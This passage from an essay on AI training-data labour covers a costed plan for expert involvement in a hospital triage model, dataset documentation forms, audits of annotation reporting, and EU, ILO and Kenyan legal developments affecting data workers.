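Companies in this market recognise expertise in one important sense, because they pay some lawyers far more than people who draw boxes around cars and ask professionals to write the standards, where their knowledge matters most. But a client who fully recognised someone's expertise would also listen if she said the question was wrong. Katya could hardly question the purpose of a project when nobody had told her what it was. She also could not know where her knowledge would end up. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to add Chinese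 model developers to its clients.

Hiring experts by the task may suit a lawyer who wants a few paid hours in the evening and no further responsibility, but it works less well for a client who doesn't yet know what to ask for.

### A staffing plan for hospital triage

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads a nurse's first notes on each emergency patient and suggests one of five levels of urgency. The nurse still makes the decision. The hospital appoints an emergency doctor, a day-shift nurse, a night-shift nurse and two patient representatives to the project. A half-time coordinator, with authority from the head of the department, arranges cover so that the clinicians can take part. The project has five stages.

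1. **Choose the problem.** Developers watch triage on both shifts. The clinicians can tell them that the project is pointless, for instance because patients wait for beds rather than for triage.
2. **Write the guidelines.** The clinicians label a pilot set and settle unclear rules. Patient representatives help decide how much worse it is to rate a patient too low than too high.
3. **Label the test data.** The model trains on urgency levels that nurses recorded in the past, so the clinicians' time can go into 1,000 test visits. Each of the three clinicians spends three minutes on every visit, or 50 hours. They disagree about 240 visits and discuss each for five minutes, which adds 20 hours per person. At five hours a week, in short sessions to limit fatigue, this takes 14 weeks.
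4. **Run a silent trial.** The model makes suggestions that the staff on duty can't see. The doctor and a nurse review 300 visits on which it differed from the nurse on duty, at six minutes each.
5. **Monitor it in use.** For the first year, the clinicians meet for three hours a month, and the patient representatives join them for one.

| Stage | Doctor | Nurses (total) | Patient representatives (total) |
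|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | 10 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Write the guidelines | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Label the test data | 70 | 140 | 0 |
| Run a silent trial | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Monitor it in use | 36 | 72 | 24 |
| Total | 166 | 302 | 54 |

Labelling takes 210 of the 522 hours. A hospital that bought only labels would save the other 312 hours, but nobody with clinical knowledge would help choose the problem or watch what happened after release.

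The plan also has to name who may stop a release. Before testing begins, the team agrees on a limit for the model's errors, such as rating no more than 3 of the 300 most urgent test visits too low. The team includes that many urgent visits because with only 20, a single mistake would be a 5% error rate. If the model exceeds the limit, the hospital doesn't release it.

If the model passes, the doctor or either nurse can still halt the release by giving a written reason. Only the medical director can overrule them, and she has to decide within two weeks because delaying a good model may also harm patients. The doctor and the two nurses can also suspend the model after release. Patient representatives can demand a review but can't stop the release, although a hospital could reasonably let them.

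Nurses can misuse a veto. Those who expect to lose their jobs because of the model have a reason to find fault with it, so the hospital should decide beforehand how to use any time the model saves.

### Is it worth the cost?

One objection is that few organisations can afford this. At invented rates of $150 an hour for the doctor, $60 for nurses and $40 for patient representatives, the experts would cost $18,900 for labelling alone and $26,280 more if they were involved throughout, for a total of $45,180. The coordinator might add $50,000, which is more than all the experts together.

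Suppose the developers cost $450,000 and a failed project wastes all of it. The extra expert time then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by about 6 percentage points. With the coordinator, the required reduction is about 17 points, which is a lot to expect. Weave's experience suggests that access to experts can decide whether a project succeeds, but two projects are too few to estimate how much it lowers the chance of failure. The calculation also leaves out harm to patients, which would justify spending more.

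The project also takes the doctor away from patients for 166 hours, or about four working weeks, which a department already short of doctors may not be able to spare. A hospital could reduce the burden by sharing the first three stages with others. If ten hospitals did so, each would spend 32 hours on the shared work and 202 on its own silent trial and monitoring, a total of 234 hours instead of 522. This would work only if the hospitals triage patients in much the same way, so they would need to compare their practices before agreeing on a single set of guidelines.

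## Documentation, law and accountability

Hospitals that use a shared labelled dataset need to know how the original team made it. Neither they nor a regulator can phone the nurse who rated a patient three years ago, so someone has to write the team's decisions down and give outsiders a way to see them.

### Three forms

Timnit Gebru and others proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the name from the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, how people can get it and who maintains it. One question is who collected the data and how much they were paid.

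In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement explains why the team chose the texts, which variety of the language they are in, in what situation people wrote or spoke them, and who the speakers and annotators are. A company that wants to moderate comments by retired Scots could then see that a dataset holds only the writing of American teenagers. *Data Statements From Technical Concept to Community Practice*, by McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, looks at how to improve the form and get more people to use it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) lists seven proposals for such forms, including "nutrition labels" and a "bill of materials".

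Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, concentrate on annotation. Their form follows a project through five stages, and these are some of its questions in shortened form:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Task | What is subjective about it? What exactly did the instructions say? What risks did annotators face, and did they know beforehand? |
| Annotators | Should some perspectives count for more? Would any be harmful to include? Does the pool represent the people a model will affect? |
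| Platform | Why this one? How could annotators contact the requester? What did they earn? |
| Analysis | What counts as quality? Why did annotators disagree? How do their answers relate to the final labels? |
| Release | Could the labels go out of date? Can annotators withdraw their data? |

Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary project that rates 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team recruits people who have experienced online harassment and rejects anyone who fails to mark several tweets that the researchers consider unambiguously toxic. It tells annotators that it expects them to disagree, but it has already turned away some of the people most likely to do so. This screening may be sensible, since the team doesn't want to employ members of hateful communities. The form shows later users that the ratings don't represent the views of ordinary Twitter users.

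### A sheet for the abuse dataset

The manager of the abuse project could combine questions from the three forms into one page. Some of the details here are new inventions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why does the dataset exist? | To train and test a model that flags abusive comments |
| What is in it? | 20,000 comments: 12,000 drawn at random and 8,000 that users had reported |
| What does "abusive" mean? | The comment attacks or demeans a person or group. Persistent polite pestering does not count |
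| What did annotators see? | The comment and the post it answered, but not the rest of the thread |
| Who were they? | Six contractors who passed a paid test and had a day of training. The team did not ask about age, religion or politics |
| What did they earn? | $20 an hour, including the test, training and waiting time |
| What were the risks? | Slurs and threats. The team warned applicants and let them skip comments without penalty |
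| How did the team settle disagreements? | By majority vote among three labels. A separate file holds all 60,000 labels |
| What went wrong? | Annotators disagreed about sarcasm, so the team rewrote the guidelines and had all the sarcastic comments labelled again |
| What is it unsuitable for? | Estimating how common abuse is on the site |
| Who maintains it? | The safety team, which looks for new insults every six months |

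The warning about unsuitable uses could prevent a serious mistake. Suppose 2% of the 12,000 random comments and 40% of the 8,000 reported ones are abusive. The dataset then contains 3,440 abusive comments, or 17.2%. A researcher who had only the comments and labels might conclude that about one in six comments on the site is abusive, when the true figure is about one in fifty.

The sheet also shows that nobody knows whether any of the six contractors belonged to the groups the comments insulted, a weakness the sheet can't fix.

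### Recording how people made the data

A sheet like this describes a finished dataset from the requester's point of view. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021), Miceli, Yang and colleagues drew on fieldwork at two data-processing companies and reported that many of the decisions behind image datasets were undocumented. Their next project, *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), proposed working with data workers to document the production process instead. Over two and a half years, the researchers held 33 interviews and five design workshops with the annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia where Miceli had studied how clients impose their categories.

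At first, the Buenos Aires company mostly documented its workers' mistakes and displayed them on a scoreboard that the whole company could see. The researchers suggested recording the background and purpose of each project instead, and the company built a wiki. Clients liked the wiki, but they asked for more and more documents, which the company's staff had to write. One team leader wondered, "who am I doing this for?" Many annotators couldn't open the full pages because clients wanted the information kept confidential, and some didn't know they were allowed to read about other projects.

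By late 2021 the Sofia company was passing 90% of its projects to data workers in Syria. Managers had designed three forms in English that most of the Syrian workers couldn't read. In one workshop, three university researchers who had commissioned labels for a harbour safety system played the part of the annotators. They listed label types, difficult cases and precision as things annotators would need to know. The real annotators added how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or those who had to look at it.

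The annotators' pay depended on information they didn't have. The company split a client's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done, and didn't consult the annotators about the team's size. If a client paid $600, for example, each member of a team of six would get $100, and adding four people would cut that to $60. The annotators therefore wanted to know who else was on a project. They also asked who the client was, where the data came from and how their feedback could reach the client.

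These workshops show what people at two companies wanted to know, but not whether answering their questions produces better labels. Managers still decided which answers to give. Workers can also gather information without their employers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a project that ran from August 2024 to March 2025, in which members of a workers' union pooled what they knew about different companies and a data scientist turned it into a map of the industry. Such a map can include links that companies would rather not publish, although its coverage depends on where the members have worked.

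### What research papers report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues conducted the largest audit of what researchers disclose, using a language model to extract details from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. They assessed each of the 2,667 annotation tasks in these papers separately because a paper may describe its dataset carefully but include almost nothing about the people who judged its model.

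Each task received a score:

score = details reported / details that apply

Ten details apply to every task, including the number of annotators, their training, their pay and whether the guidelines are available. Tasks about subjective or social matters have five more: age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. The score excludes details that make no sense for a task, such as agreement when there was only one annotator. It is the percentage of applicable details that the paper reports, so a paper that gives 10 of 16 scores 62.5%. Every detail counts equally, so stating the number of items adds as much to the score as publishing the guidelines.

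Papers usually said how they had recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks), what expertise the annotators had (86.5%) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). Only 34.1% released guidelines, 24.0% reported language proficiency and 18.7% mentioned training. Many details became more common over time, but not all:

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
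| A specific rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

About 60% of tasks had no named measure of agreement, though some of these had no agreement to measure. The published breakdown also lists an agreement *value* as reported for more than 99% of tasks, which can't be right if most had no named measure.

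Tasks that created a dataset were better documented than tasks that evaluated a model's output. This matters because a paper's main claim often depends on the evaluation. If a paper reports that people preferred its chatbot, readers need to know whether those people were strangers or the chatbot's developers. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech did not have better documentation scores overall, even though annotators' backgrounds matter more for such topics.

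When a paper omits these details, readers can't tell whether the annotators were trained or paid. The true reporting rates may be lower, because the team found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", and papers that mention annotation there may describe it more fully.

### Did the checklist help?

In 2022, the main language-technology conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting was better afterwards, but it had already been improving, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the checklist's effect. Suppose the average reporting score was 40, 43, 46 and 49 in the four years before a checklist, and 52, 53, 54 and 55 in the four years after. The four-year average rises by 9 points, from 44.5 to 53.5. But if the earlier trend had continued, the later scores would have been 52, 55, 58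 and 61, with an average of 56.5, which is 3 points higher than the average after the checklist.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a similar pattern, with scores rising steadily until 2021, modestly in 2022 and more slowly after that. They found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement.

The slowdown in scores after 2022 doesn't show that the checklist was useless. It drew on one that NeurIPS had introduced in 2021, so authors may have started to change their habits before 2022. Scores may also have slowed because authors were already including the details that were easiest to add. Model evaluations report less and make up a growing share of papers, but this can't fully explain the slowdown, because scores levelled off for new datasets too. With only four yearly averages before and after the change, and no comparable group of authors without a checklist,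 the data can't distinguish between these explanations. A conference could learn more by giving the checklist to a randomly chosen half of its authors.

### Data rules in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets binding rules for data in "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and emergency triage. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage how they design, collect and prepare their data, including annotation, labelling and cleaning. They must state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, look for biases and identify gaps. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Providers must also describe their labelling procedures in the technical file they keep for the authorities.

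The phrase "free of errors" in Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes close to treating labels as measurements. It is easier to apply to a picture of a horse labelled "ship" than to a patient on the border between two levels of urgency, and the article doesn't specify whose judgement settles such a case.

The rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching rules, but by October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had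 appeared. The amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

The hospital's triage model would be high-risk, but the abuse filter probably would not, since content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

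Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty. Since August 2025, they have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and enforcement began a year later. The summary can help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles, but it doesn't have to include what annotators earned. Both duties concern the data and give annotators no rights at work.

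### Labour law for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, does give workers rights. It covers people who work in the EU through digital labour platforms, online or in person, wherever the platform is based. It doesn't cover people who work outside the EU, such as Oskarina Fuentes, the platform worker in Colombia. If the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms also have to explain their automated systems and let people ask for a human review of important decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

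An international treaty could cover data workers. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts historic rules for app-based workers* (2026) lists data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses.

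The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers employees and self-employed people alike. Several of its articles match complaints by data workers:

- Platforms must give workers accurate information about their pay and any deductions.
- Workers can ask for a written explanation when an automated decision seriously harms their access to work, and for a review if it closes their account or withholds money.
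- Workers can leave a situation that they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to life or health, without undue consequences.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the last of these as protecting online workers from having to keep viewing harmful content. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. A court might instead decide that a disturbing photograph is not an "imminent" danger.

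The protection on pay is weaker. Platforms must pay what they owe in full and on time, but the convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed. The convention doesn't prohibit self-employment, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) points out. But governments must classify people mainly by the facts of their work, so a contract that calls someone self-employed should not determine their status by itself.

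The convention defines a platform as an organisation that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate work. An annotation company with ordinary managers, like the one in Buenos Aires, may therefore fall outside this definition, leaving its employees with only ordinary labour law to rely on. The Syrian annotators' position is less clear, because their work came through two organisations and neither was obviously a platform. Governments can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers from the convention. The convention does not entitle annotators to know what their labels are for.

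| Law | Whom it covers | Data workers it misses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | All, since it regulates data and not work | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, training summary | Providers of general-purpose models | All, for the same reason | Applies |
| Platform Work Directive | People doing platform work in the EU | Platform workers elsewhere, and staff of ordinary annotation companies | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |
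| ILO convention | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | People in other countries, and probably staff of ordinary annotation companies | Not in force |

The convention takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it, so it can't be in force before June 2027. It will bind only the countries that ratify it. The United States, where many annotators and most of the largest requesters are, has ratified few ILO conventions.

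### Company disclosure and a case in Kenya

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, companies reveal little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores leading AI developers on what they make public. The first edition had seven questions about data labour, including who employed the workers, where they lived, what they earned and what instructions they received. The ten companies averaged about 17% of the available points on these questions. In the December 2025 edition, the average score across all subjects was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The questions and the list of companies had changed, so the fall is not an exact measure of growing secrecy. A low score also doesn't show how well a company treats its workers, since a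 developer could pay them generously without disclosing it.

Courts can require companies to answer workers' claims. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Nairobi, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022 over his working conditions. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year, after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya. The court did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

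Many annotators also work for a contractor and have never dealt directly with the company that uses their labels. If that company can be sued where the work takes place, it has a reason to ask how its contractors treat their workers. The ruling doesn't settle who is responsible for pay or psychological harm, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

### Box-ticking, secrecy and privacy

Critics of documentation have plenty of evidence that it becomes a formality. Reviews of NeurIPS datasets found no sign that documentation was improving, and the wiki in Buenos Aires shifted from serving the workers' needs to serving the clients'. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' score could have a similar effect if conferences adopted it as a target, because a paper earns the point for training whether the training lasted a week or ten minutes.

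Specific answers in dataset documentation are harder to fake. An auditor can check "$20 an hour, including training" against the payroll, but "Annotators received fair pay" is too vague to verify. The annotators could also quickly spot a false answer if someone showed them the form. A short form that they can correct may therefore be more useful than a long one that only the requester sees. The requester should pay them for the time they spend reviewing it.

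Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. It sometimes does, because detailed rubrics could show competitors what an unreleased product will do. The ILO convention also directs governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. But not every reader needs the same information. A regulator can inspect guidelines in confidence, and a company can publish them after the product's release. Annotators need to know the pay, the risks and the general purpose before they accept the work. A client can usually tell them that they are training a system to write marketing copy, for example, without naming the product. Katya learned less than that about her work at Mercor.

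Disclosing details about annotators can also expose them. If a project has only six contractors, documentation that mentions a 63-year-old woman identifies her to her colleagues. If the file of raw labels also gives each annotator's age, they can look up every joke about religion that she marked as acceptable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that calls for demographic details shouldn't push researchers to collect sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. A large project can publish totals for the whole pool, but a small one may have to leave the details out and explain why, even when readers have good reason to want them.

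The annotators who worked with the Sofia company wanted the documentation to state what a project paid, but they wanted each person's earnings to stay private. Their output was recorded in a shared spreadsheet that any colleague could read and change.
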